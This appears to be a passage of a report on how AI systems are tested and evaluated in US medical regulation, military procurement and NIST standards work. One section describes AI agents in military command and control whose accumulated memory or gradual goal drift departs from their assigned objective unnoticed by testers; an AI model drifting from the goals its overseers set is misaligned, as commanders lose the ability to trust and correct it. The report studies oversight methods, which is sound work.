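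The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains its current view. In broad terms, software for health professionals falls outside device review if it works from ordinary clinical information, supports the professional's decision without dictating it, and shows its reasoning well enough for the professional to check. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as heart traces, still counts as a device. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, by the law firm Katten, summarises the guidance similarly. A program that suggests several antibiotics and cites the guideline behind each would probably fall outside review, while one that reads a chest X-ray would not.

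Sepsis scores are close to the boundary between software that the FDA regulates as a device and software that it does not. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated any software that produced a risk score for a specific disease as a device, but the agency has now deleted that statement, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports. It has also removed most of the wording that made software for urgent decisions a device, although National Law Review found at least one passage that still does so and suggested that the FDA may have left it in by mistake. CITI Program, a training organisation, nevertheless lists sepsis alarms among the examples that the FDA still treats as devices. A developer might reasonably conclude that an urgent alarm needs clearance but be unsure about a risk score that only appears in the patient's record. The new guidance does not directly address medical chatbots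 or programs that write up consultations, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

The exemption relies on the clinician to catch bad advice, just as the low rating for altitude software relies on the pilot. That works when the advice cites a guideline the doctor can look up, but it works poorly for a statistical score. Epic said hospital administrators could see its model's full formula and inputs, but nobody could have told from the formula that the model would miss two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, which took the records of thousands of patients to find out.

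### The plan for shared laboratories

Many hospitals lack the staff to run such a test. In late 2023 the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test for them. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their data would reflect its different populations. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the fullest account of what followed.

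A 2025 pilot showed how a laboratory might have worked. Two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supplied patient data without names to a company called BeeKeeper AI. Developers of heart-failure software could have their models tested on those data inside a secure computing system.

Critics of the wider plan, including the venture capital firm a16z, feared that Microsoft, Google and large health systems would control which products reached the market. Republican members of Congress shared this concern and asked how the laboratories' work would differ from the FDA's authority to approve devices. Two senior federal health officials held non-voting seats on the coalition's board until July 2024, which made the coalition look more like an arm of government. In December 2024 four Republican members asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to withdraw its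 support, citing possible conflicts of interest, according to *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Cost was a more practical problem. At a meeting in October 2024, the coalition's members were still asking who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Early in 2025, one of the country's wealthiest hospitals told Anderson that it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He concluded that hospitals cared more about monitoring the software they already had than about testing new software before buying it. The coalition dropped the laboratories and began to promote companies that sell monitoring and management tools. Anderson now calls the original plan a mistake.

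The federal government turned against the coalition only later. The Biden administration had supported shared laboratories, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to assess so much software. In October 2025 the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused the coalition of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and ruled out taxpayers' money for assurance laboratories. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review) quoted O'Neill as saying, "They don't speak for us." Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. The health department has since concentrated on adoption, asking the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care and presenting an update in June 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (HHS, 2026).

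Smaller efforts have taken the network's place. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for software that predicts heart disease, and several organisations now sell certification. The EU helps fund test sites for health AI, but the United States has no public equivalent.

The objection to industry control was reasonable, because a laboratory that depends on funding from large developers has a motive to be hard on their rivals. The objection about duplication is much weaker for software that the FDA does not review. Anderson was also right that testing before purchase is not enough, given how much one sepsis model's performance varied between four health systems. But a shared test could have revealed the weakness of Epic's first model before hundreds of hospitals installed it.

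Hospitals can run such a test without a national network or a central store of patient data. Wong, Currey and colleagues agreed on one method, ran it separately in each health system and pooled only the results, so no patient records left the hospitals. Their study appeared three and a half years after Epic released the new version. If public money supported a standing group of hospitals, including small and rural ones, they could begin the same work before a product went on sale and continue it after each major update.

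## Armed forces: testing AI bought from private suppliers

Unlike many hospitals, which have nobody to test the software they buy, the US Department of Defense employs professional testers, runs its own test ranges and can refuse to field a system that fails. But wars are rare and each differs from the last, so the department has no equivalent of the thousands of patient records that researchers used to expose the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. Its systems also face an enemy who will look for their mistakes.

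### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing, which is mostly verification, checks whether a system meets the specification in its contract. Operational testing, which is mostly validation, checks whether ordinary troops can carry out their mission with the system in realistic conditions.

A contract might require a drone's camera system to recognise 90 per cent of tanks from three kilometres away. Developmental testers would fly the drone over tanks parked at measured distances. Operational testers would give it to a regular unit, hide the tanks, jam the radio link and see whether the unit found the tanks in time to act. The system could pass the first test and fail the second if it raised so many false alarms that the operators ignored them.

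The Air Force Test Center does the Air Force's developmental testing, and a separate Operational Test and Evaluation Center does most of its operational testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a system that fails developmental testing usually goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing usually goes back to developmental testing.

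The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (below, the Pentagon's test office) oversees the test plans of the services' own testers, assesses the results and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. A different Pentagon office writes guidance on developmental testing.

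This sequence suits an aircraft whose design is nearly settled when operational testing begins, but a learned model must repeat both kinds of test each time it is retrained. The National Academies committee on Air Force testing found no clear line between the two phases for AI. It also found that the operational units due to receive AI models had no trained staff or equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify the models.

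### Testing a target-recognition model

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government testers advice on each stage of this work. It covers mainly machine learning and leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. The example below applies its advice to a model that finds tanks in drone video.

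The testers first verify the data by checking that the labels are correct, that there are enough images and that nobody has planted misleading ones. They then validate the data by checking that the images suit the mission, including its terrain, weather and enemy vehicles, and that any synthetic images are equivalent to real ones. For example, 50,000 correctly labelled photographs of tanks in a desert could pass verification but would fail validation for a war in a snowy forest. Developers should supply a data card, which records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers altered them and what their limitations are. The testers can then look for problems that the card leaves out.

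Next, the testers check that the developers' measure of the model's performance fits the mission. In the guidebook's example of a chemical-attack detector, if the contract rewards only successful detections, training will push up the false-alarm rate, perhaps until the detector is useless. The same can happen with tanks. Suppose the drone films 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 20 are tanks. At a sensitive setting, the model finds 19 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles, or about 100 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it finds 16 tanks and raises about 10 false alarms. The sensitive setting might suit an analyst deciding where to send a second drone. The stricter one is safer for recommending targets, though about 10 of its 26 alerts would still be wrong. The right setting depends on what commanders will do with the alerts, which a standard accuracy score doesn't take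 into account.

The testers also have to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A learned model can fail abruptly between two test points, whereas traditional test designs try a system at selected distances and light levels and rely on its performance changing smoothly in between. The guidebook therefore recommends searching for failures, using each result to choose the next test, and using mathematical proof where possible. Automating the search requires a simulator that the department has already accepted as realistic enough.

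The model then goes into the drone, whose small computer has limited power and cooling. If the model is too unreliable to use alone, engineers can add runtime assurance. A monitor checks each input and output, and switches to a simpler but more dependable method when the model's output may be unreliable, for example because the scene looks unlike anything in the training data. This resembles the proposal in aviation to fall back on a trusted table when a collision-avoidance network might be wrong. Testers must then also check that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens in time, and that the simpler method is good enough for the mission.

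If a person confirms each alert, the testers have to assess the person and the model together. Suppose a rested operator rejects 90 per cent of the 100 daily false alarms, so 10 get through. If the same operator rejects only 70 per cent when tired, 30 get through, more than the number of real tanks. The model's own test score would be the same on both days. The guidebook describes established measures of workload and trust, but says that measures of how well people and machines work as a team are still developing. It also warns against relying on good outcomes alone, because a team that made the right decision without a valid reason may not do so in other conditions.

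Testing continues after the system enters service, and each new version needs tests of both its average and its worst-case performance. A Pentagon directive requires two additional reviews for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Before formal development, a panel checks that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that the test plans are adequate. Before fielding, reviewers check that the testing was complete and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

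### What the purchasing rules cover

Good guidance helps only if the programme office, the team managing a purchase, finds and uses it. The department's main set of rules for buying custom software is the software acquisition pathway, which it introduced in 2020 to encourage small, frequent releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway and related policies contain guidance for programme offices on handling AI.

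Lugo and Davis invented two purchases and followed both through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It would run on computers near the front with unreliable connections. The other was a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans. Both purchases follow the same rules, so a gap in the guidance that affects only the first probably comes from the AI. They then rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

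| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit, but only with supplementary guidance | The core rules say little about pass criteria for a model whose results vary |
| Data | Partial | Standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to record which data, model and software went into each release |
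| Support and updates | Partial | What fall in performance should trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | What evidence of human control the office needs before development starts |

The core rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, even the explicit rating for testing depends on separate guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A programme office that missed this guidance might test the model like ordinary software, using a fixed list of pass-or-fail cases, and never measure how its performance changes with terrain or weather.

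The author with experience of defence purchasing assigned all the ratings alone, and another analyst might well have rated testing as partial. The study also covers documents and hypothetical purchases, whereas real programme offices may fill the gaps themselves or ignore clear guidance. Still, the proposed remedy would take little effort. Lugo and Davis suggest a branch of the pathway for AI, with a compulsory annex on data and stated triggers for retraining, returning to an earlier version and seeking new approval. Much of the advice on testing already exists, and the department would mainly have to move that advice to where programme offices will see it.

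### AI agents in command and control

In June 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing when it announced the programme. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

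One assumption behind the usual formulas is that repeated trials are independent. An agent works through a chain of steps, and an early mistake changes the later ones, so its errors are linked. If they were independent, an agent that made a serious error in 1 per cent of steps would complete a 50-step plan without one about 60 per cent of the time. When errors are linked, the formulas can make the results of repeated trials look more certain than they are.

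The assumption that test results stay valid until someone changes the system may also fail. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships from one officer's watch to the next. It carries forward its own inferences along with the sensor readings, and the new officer cannot tell which is which. This accumulated memory may make the agent behave differently from the version that passed the tests, but nothing triggers a new test because nobody has installed an update.

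The published practices are least developed for the period after fielding. Existing monitoring detects changes in input data better than changes in an agent's behaviour. Richard and colleagues found no method for setting a new performance baseline when a system's behaviour has changed without an update, and no agreed way to distinguish sensible changes of priority from goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned objective. For example, an agent that moves a surveillance drone from a port to a road issues the same order whether it has responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent.

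These findings describe the public record, and classified programmes may have better methods. The researchers interviewed people they knew, and mostly inferred the problems from how agents work rather than from experiments. The inference about memory is still hard to dispute, because a rule that requires retesting only when the software version changes will miss any change that leaves the version number the same.

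Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims. For example, a developer may be unable to show that a planning agent always behaves well, but could show that other software blocks it from sending orders to weapons. They also suggest giving test evidence an expiry date, which is probably the most practical of their proposals because it forces a new test even when nobody has noticed a change.

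### How far commercial methods carry over

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the Air Force could not use commercial tools for training, monitoring and updating AI without modifying them. It had heard from defence contractors, a standards group and the vehicle-safety team at NVIDIA, which sells much of the computing equipment these tools need. The committee's conclusion is now three years old, but most of its reasons do not depend on which products are on sale.

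Some commercial methods clearly carry over to military use. For Project Maven, which uses computer vision to analyse intelligence imagery, one contractor built a system that tests models on withheld data, cutting evaluation time from months to hours. NVIDIA's design for cars pairs a neural network with rule-based software and a module that chooses between them, much like the runtime assurance in the Pentagon's guidebook. Several of the differences the committee listed also reflected differences in investment. Successful companies had well-organised data, consistent computing systems and large simulators, while the Air Force had built its own piecemeal. The Air Force was behind, but that is not evidence that the companies' methods are unsuitable for military use.

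Poor connections are a more lasting obstacle. Many commercial tools are designed for a constant, fast link to a data centre. A fleet of driverless cars can send back difficult cases and receive an improved model, but a unit at the front may have no link for days. The committee expected that some units would need small computers and trained staff so they could retrain and retest models in the field.

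Military data are also scarce. Developers of driverless cars can record ordinary traffic every day, but armed forces cannot collect thousands of images of a new enemy tank in combat before a war starts. Synthetic images can fill part of the gap, but testers need at least some real images to check them against.

The largest difference is the enemy, who can create conditions that were rare in the tests. Suppose testers show the tank detector 5,000 pictures of tanks, including 100 of tanks under camouflage netting. It misses 2 per cent of the uncovered tanks and 60 of the 100 covered ones, so its overall detection rate is about 97 per cent. An enemy who discovers the weakness will put netting on every tank, and the rate will fall to 40 per cent. Banks face a similar problem with criminals who adapt to fraud detectors, so commercial experience is relevant. But a bank can usually see its losses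 and correct the model, while an army may never learn which tanks its drones missed.

Secrecy limits who can help test military AI. An outside laboratory needs security clearance before it can receive classified data, and independent researchers cannot check results that are kept secret from them. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that even a public request for bids can reveal a weakness in current systems.

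The armed forces also depend on contracts for access that a company testing its own product already has. Waymo, for example, has its own model, training data and driving records, whereas a programme office has only what its supplier agreed to hand over. Without the training data, testers cannot check whether they included any of the test images, and without access to the model's internals, they can only feed it inputs and observe the outputs. Existing rules require offices to plan early for the rights they will need. But Lugo and Davis warn that an office may obtain enough rights to field the first version but not the labels and records needed to retrain it. These are much easier to negotiate before signing, when the supplier still has competitors.

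Militaries have to balance speed against testing when they update AI systems. The Pentagon's test office told the Air Force committee that systems with critical missions, especially lethal ones, should go through operational testing before troops receive any substantive update. If the enemy changes its camouflage every month and a full test takes six weeks, the troops will always have an outdated model. But an untested update could be worse than an old model. The committee suggested shorter tests in realistic simulations, scaled to the size of the change. The tester and the supplier could also agree in advance on limits that each new version must meet, following the precedent of the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

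The committee's conclusion therefore holds, with the qualification that test methods carry over to military use better than test results do. A search for worst-case failures works much the same way on a car as on a drone, but a good score on city streets is weak evidence of performance against an enemy who is hiding.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (The Washington Times, 2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He later argued that accepting more risk in purchasing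 would reduce the risk in operations. This argument makes some sense, since troops can also die waiting for equipment.

The memo also ended contractor support within seven days. The office had relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, to provide specialists and store test data. CBS News reported that the institute lost all its work for the office, and the office's staff then went about two months without access to the central test data.

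Critics objected that nobody else could do the job independently. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, accepted that the services have their own testers but said someone must check their work. He warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that a weapon's builders or programme managers might not admit that a test was inadequate.

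The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table shows the number of authorised civilian posts in the whole office and in some of its main areas.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
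| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the drop came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from staff cuts. Despite the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, including expertise in electronic warfare.

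Oversight is most limited for programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests required by law. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate responsible for emerging technologies. In 2023 an official from the office had told the Air Force committee that the office's established test designs were not sufficient for AI. The office now has fewer people to develop new ones.

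Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also asked for a report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026. By the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. In August two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded the reports' return and asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*; letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

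GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office that was cut back is responsible for finding and documenting such faults, and the public can no longer read its reports on the website. The estimated saving is small compared with the $13.4 billion the department planned for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, so one serious fault in a large programme could cancel it out.

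The department can buy AI faster without testing it less. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies, including involving testers from the start, testing in short cycles and getting regular user feedback. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five, but according to the Office of Senator Warren it had acted on none by August 2026. For a target-recognition model, involving testers early could save time as well as prevent harm. If a tester notices at the start that all the training images show deserts, the tester can have the supplier collect images of other terrain before it builds the model.

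## The US standards agency's attempts at a general method

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. It can measure how well systems perform, bring companies and researchers together, and draft documents for others to adopt, but it cannot require anyone to use them. Nor can it keep a product off the market, whereas the Pentagon can refuse to field a weapon that fails its tests.

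Measurement is NIST's oldest role in AI. The agency began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its web page *SI measurement and evaluation*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI.

NIST's AI Consortium brings together more than 280 companies, universities and non-profit groups. In May 2026 NIST dropped the word "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted the group's focus to innovation and adoption. Six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation (The National, 2026). Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

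### From a zero draft to a standard

Standards bodies work by consensus among whichever experts take part, which can be slow and leaves out many of the people a standard affects. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to help with both problems by writing "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals for standards written before any standards committee takes them up. For each one, NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects public comments, writes a full draft, revises it and then submits it to a standards body.

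NIST chose TEVV as one of its first two topics. It plans to send its draft on the subject to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI agrees, it will propose the draft to a joint subcommittee of the international bodies ISO and IEC. If the subcommittee accepts the draft, national delegations can rewrite any part of it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) says that from then on the agency will have no more influence than a typical contributor.

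The method can therefore save time at the start of the process, but the delegations still have to agree at the end. Even the start has been slow. NIST took comments on its TEVV outline until September 2025 and still listed that topic as an outline on 30 July 2026, although its other topic, public documentation of models and data sets, had reached a full draft. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) described the documents on both topics as released zero drafts, which for TEVV seems to mean the outline.

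### The outline for a testing standard

The outline arranges the four terms in a hierarchy. Evaluation is the general activity, verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of several methods. The table applies these definitions to the delivery van from the first section.

| Term | Meaning in the outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A documented judgement of how far something meets set criteria | A haulage company compares three suppliers' obstacle detectors |
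| Verification | An evaluation of whether a system meets the specification its makers worked to | Does the detector find 99.5 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight? |
| Validation | An evaluation of whether a system suits a particular use | Is the detector good enough for this company's routes and speeds? |
| Testing | A fixed, repeatable procedure that measures a defined characteristic | Run the detector on 20,000 labelled images and count the misses |

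The hierarchy makes it clearer which tasks each party can do. A supplier needs only the specification to verify its detector, but validation requires knowledge of the buyer's routes, drivers and weather. According to the outline, a model's developer usually doesn't know how the end user will apply it, while the user lacks the developer's technical knowledge, so neither can do both verification and validation alone. Military buyers face this problem when their contracts do not give them the training data.

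The outline lists several of the first section's reasons why AI is hard to test, such as results that go out of date when the system changes. Another reason it lists is that the number of situations grows much faster than any test budget. Ten conditions, such as rain, glare and traffic, with four settings each, produce about a million combinations.

Evaluators also have to choose between measures that are consistent and measures that capture what they care about. Suppose a company wants to know whether drivers trust the van's automatic braking to the right degree. Counting overrides is reliable because any two evaluators would get the same number. But a driver who never overrides the system may trust it for good reasons or may have stopped watching the road. Evaluators could interview drivers to distinguish these cases, but the results would be more subjective.

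NIST does not prescribe particular tests because it considers the field too unsettled. Its planned standard would help an organisation set objectives, choose methods and document the result. The documentation advice is the most useful part for safety. Under that advice, an evaluation report should state what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they apply to other conditions and how long they are likely to hold. More than half of the FDA's public summaries of medical AI in the study described earlier would fall short because they gave no sample size.

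### What industry wanted to add

Three comments from September 2025 show what business groups and a large AI platform thought was missing. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, requested eight changes in a letter from its technology centre, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025). It wanted adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, to move from an appendix to the core of the standard. It also asked for "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that each weakness they find gets fixed. The other requests were for more on AI agents, monitoring after deployment, a scale for the severity of failures, checks on where models come from, examples from particular sectors, and a clearer distinction between the evaluator's purpose and the threats to the system.

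TechNet (2025), which represents technology company executives, supported nearly all of these changes and added some detail. One suggestion was an adversarial simulator that learns which conditions make an autonomous system fail. For the van, it might find that the detector fails when low sun reflects from a wet road behind a pedestrian in pale clothing. This method finds faults efficiently, but it cannot provide a failure rate because the simulator is designed to search for the worst cases.

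TechNet also proposed a shared library of mathematically defined metrics, so that customers could compare suppliers. For severity, it suggested adapting the scoring system that security specialists use for software vulnerabilities. That would be difficult in safety-critical work, because the same error can be trivial in one product and fatal in another. For example, a detector that misses small objects does little harm in a system that counts parked cars, but can do serious harm in one that brakes for children. A general scale would also have to fit with the hazard grading methods already used for cars, aircraft and medical devices.

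Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than two million public AI models, commented mostly on whether test results mean what they appear to mean. It wanted the standard to include methods from psychology and the social sciences for checking measurements. One such check is to change a question's format or the order of its possible answers. If a model's score then drops, the model may have memorised patterns without understanding the subject.

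Hugging Face also asked for rules on contamination, where test questions leak to the model. It cited evidence that models could retrieve about 3 per cent of benchmark questions from public sources, and that performance fell by 15 per cent when researchers removed the leak. If that drop applies only to the leaked questions, the effect on the whole score would be about half a percentage point. Leaks into the training data are harder to detect and could matter much more. The company wanted regular audits for leaks, tests that change over time, and criteria for retiring a test once most models get nearly full marks. It also wanted accepted thresholds for validity and reliability, and machine-readable test results.

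The two business groups' changes would make the standard more like a security manual, while Hugging Face's would make it stricter about measurement. None of the three asked for a general pass mark. The rules on uncertainty and contamination look like the better first additions, because they apply as much to AI that reads mammograms as to AI that drives cars, and they would not require NIST to decide which tests each industry should use.

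### Assessments built to order

In August 2026 NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, that explains in more detail how an organisation could design its own assessment. Its four-stage method covers anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, puts the AI system through a set of Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The public had until 6 October to comment.

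*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The following example, which is not from the draft, shows how a hospital might use them to decide whether to buy a sepsis alert.

1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital writes down what it wants to learn. It might ask whether the alert finds patients early enough to change their treatment, without giving nurses more false alarms than they can handle.
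2. **Define and construct.** It turns these aims into things it can measure. The Blocks might be early detection, false alarms and nurses' workload. The Events might be a run on last year's patient records and a month in which the software calculates alerts but does not show them to staff, followed by a trial on two wards. The Tools might include a program that compares alerts with diagnoses and a questionnaire for nurses.
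3. **Apply and measure.** It carries out the Events. The records might show that the software catches 60 per cent of cases, but that half of those alerts come after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It asks what the results mean for its decision. Only 30 per cent of patients with sepsis would get a useful early alert, so a sensitivity of 60 per cent would have given the hospital too favourable an impression.

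Working in this order has a clear advantage over starting with whatever test is available. A hospital that started from its clinical aim would have been more likely to check whether Epic's first sepsis model flagged sepsis before its doctors recognized it. But the framework can't provide the staff, data or statistical skill needed for the work.

### Running models on withheld data

In NIST's third product, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST and the data provider design the test. NIST launched it in July 2026, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The data provider submits a data set that outsiders cannot see and a task to perform on it, and a developer submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data in an isolated computing environment, scores the results and publishes them under the model's name with a measure of uncertainty.

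The test data are sequestered, and every developer faces the same task and scoring method. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its own problem without having to build a test system. This makes AITE a small version of the shared test facility described in the first section, which no single company had enough reason to pay for. AITE could also use some sensitive data, because NIST plans to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, but it could not use classified military data.

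The programme opened with three image-analysis tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes.

| Test | Why the task is useful | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Helping to tune tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variants | Checking genetic differences for reference data sets | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

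Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the model's answers and the correct ones, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms into one number. In its usual form it is

cost = (cost of a miss × share of images with an event × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share without an event × false-alarm rate)

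Suppose 1 per cent of images show an emergency. Model A misses 10 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other images. Model B misses 2 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the other images. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, A does less harm, averaging 0.07 per image against B's 0.11, where a false alarm counts as 1. If a miss is 200 times as bad, B does less harm, at 0.14 against 0.22. The ranking depends on how much worse a miss is judged to be, and a fire service may judge that differently from the designers of the test.

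At launch, AITE had results from only one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST called "Example Model 1". That was enough to show that the system worked but not to compare developers. NIST planned to begin evaluating submitted models in August and to accept very few at first. NIST (2026) eventually wants a fully automated service with hundreds of tasks and data sets.

Even a full service of this kind could not show that a system is safe enough for the most critical uses. If a model got all 10,000 genome trials right, the 3/p rule from the first section would support the claim that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000. This is useful for a laboratory tool but far from one failure in a billion hours. NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that nobody should expect similar results on new data and tasks, and that a score is not an endorsement.

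### Flexible methods and comparable results

TEVV-Athlon and AITE have opposite weaknesses. A TEVV-Athlon can closely fit one hospital or one delivery company, but two organisations that follow it may produce results that can't be compared. One maker of obstacle detectors might report that its product finds 99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres by day, while another might report 97 per cent within 30 metres, averaged over day and night. A buyer can't tell from these figures which detector is safer. AITE gives comparable scores, but only for the tasks in its collection, which may have little to do with the buyer's roads.

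Marks, a consultant on technology risk, argues that the flexibility is worth having. In his experience, organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being useful once people target it. A published list of driving tests could lose its value if developers tuned their software to it. Marks wants managers to ask what an evaluation proved and what it left out, rather than whether the system passed.

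That is good advice for a manager with time and expertise, but someone still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether the van may go on the road. If a flexible method has no threshold, a company can also easily look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough. The Swedish mammography researchers avoided this by fixing in advance how many extra interval cancers they would accept. NIST could ask organisations to record their thresholds, and the reasons for them, before testing starts, without requiring everybody to use the same one.

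Comparability does not require identical tests either. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in real use, proposes that organisations share concepts and metrics but study them in their own settings, because methods rich in local detail often produce results that are hard to compare across sites. Similarly, the four health systems in the study of Epic's newer sepsis model needed different alert thresholds, but their results were comparable because the definition of sepsis and the target of catching 60 per cent of cases stayed the same.

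TechNet's metrics library could support this approach, but TechNet wants organisations to choose the measures that suit them, which gives each supplier a reason to pick those on which its product looks best. A small compulsory core of measures for each type of product would prevent that, and organisations could choose the rest. NIST could draft the core, but only a regulator or a large buyer could require it. Those bodies would also have to set the pass mark, because it depends on how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits, and a measurement agency has no authority to decide that for the public.

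### Borrowing test results from a similar system

Some tests, such as sending a driverless van towards a crowd to see whether it stops, are too dangerous or expensive to run on the real system. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a NIST white paper by Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), suggests running such tests on a proxy, a less dangerous system that works in a similar way, and applying the results to the critical one. The proxy for a driverless car might be a robot vacuum cleaner or a robot that sprays weeds.

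The process has five phases. Engineers first decide whether the system is critical, for example because it belongs to a sector such as energy, transport or health care. Second, they look for proxies that match it on physical environment, purpose, operating characteristics, learning algorithms and development techniques. Third, they run ordinary tests on the proxies and the critical system to check that they behave alike. Fourth, they write misuse cases, which describe what could go wrong, and rank them by risk. One misuse case for the weed-killing robot is a camera failure that causes it to spray poison on an animal or a person. Finally, they test these cases on the proxies.

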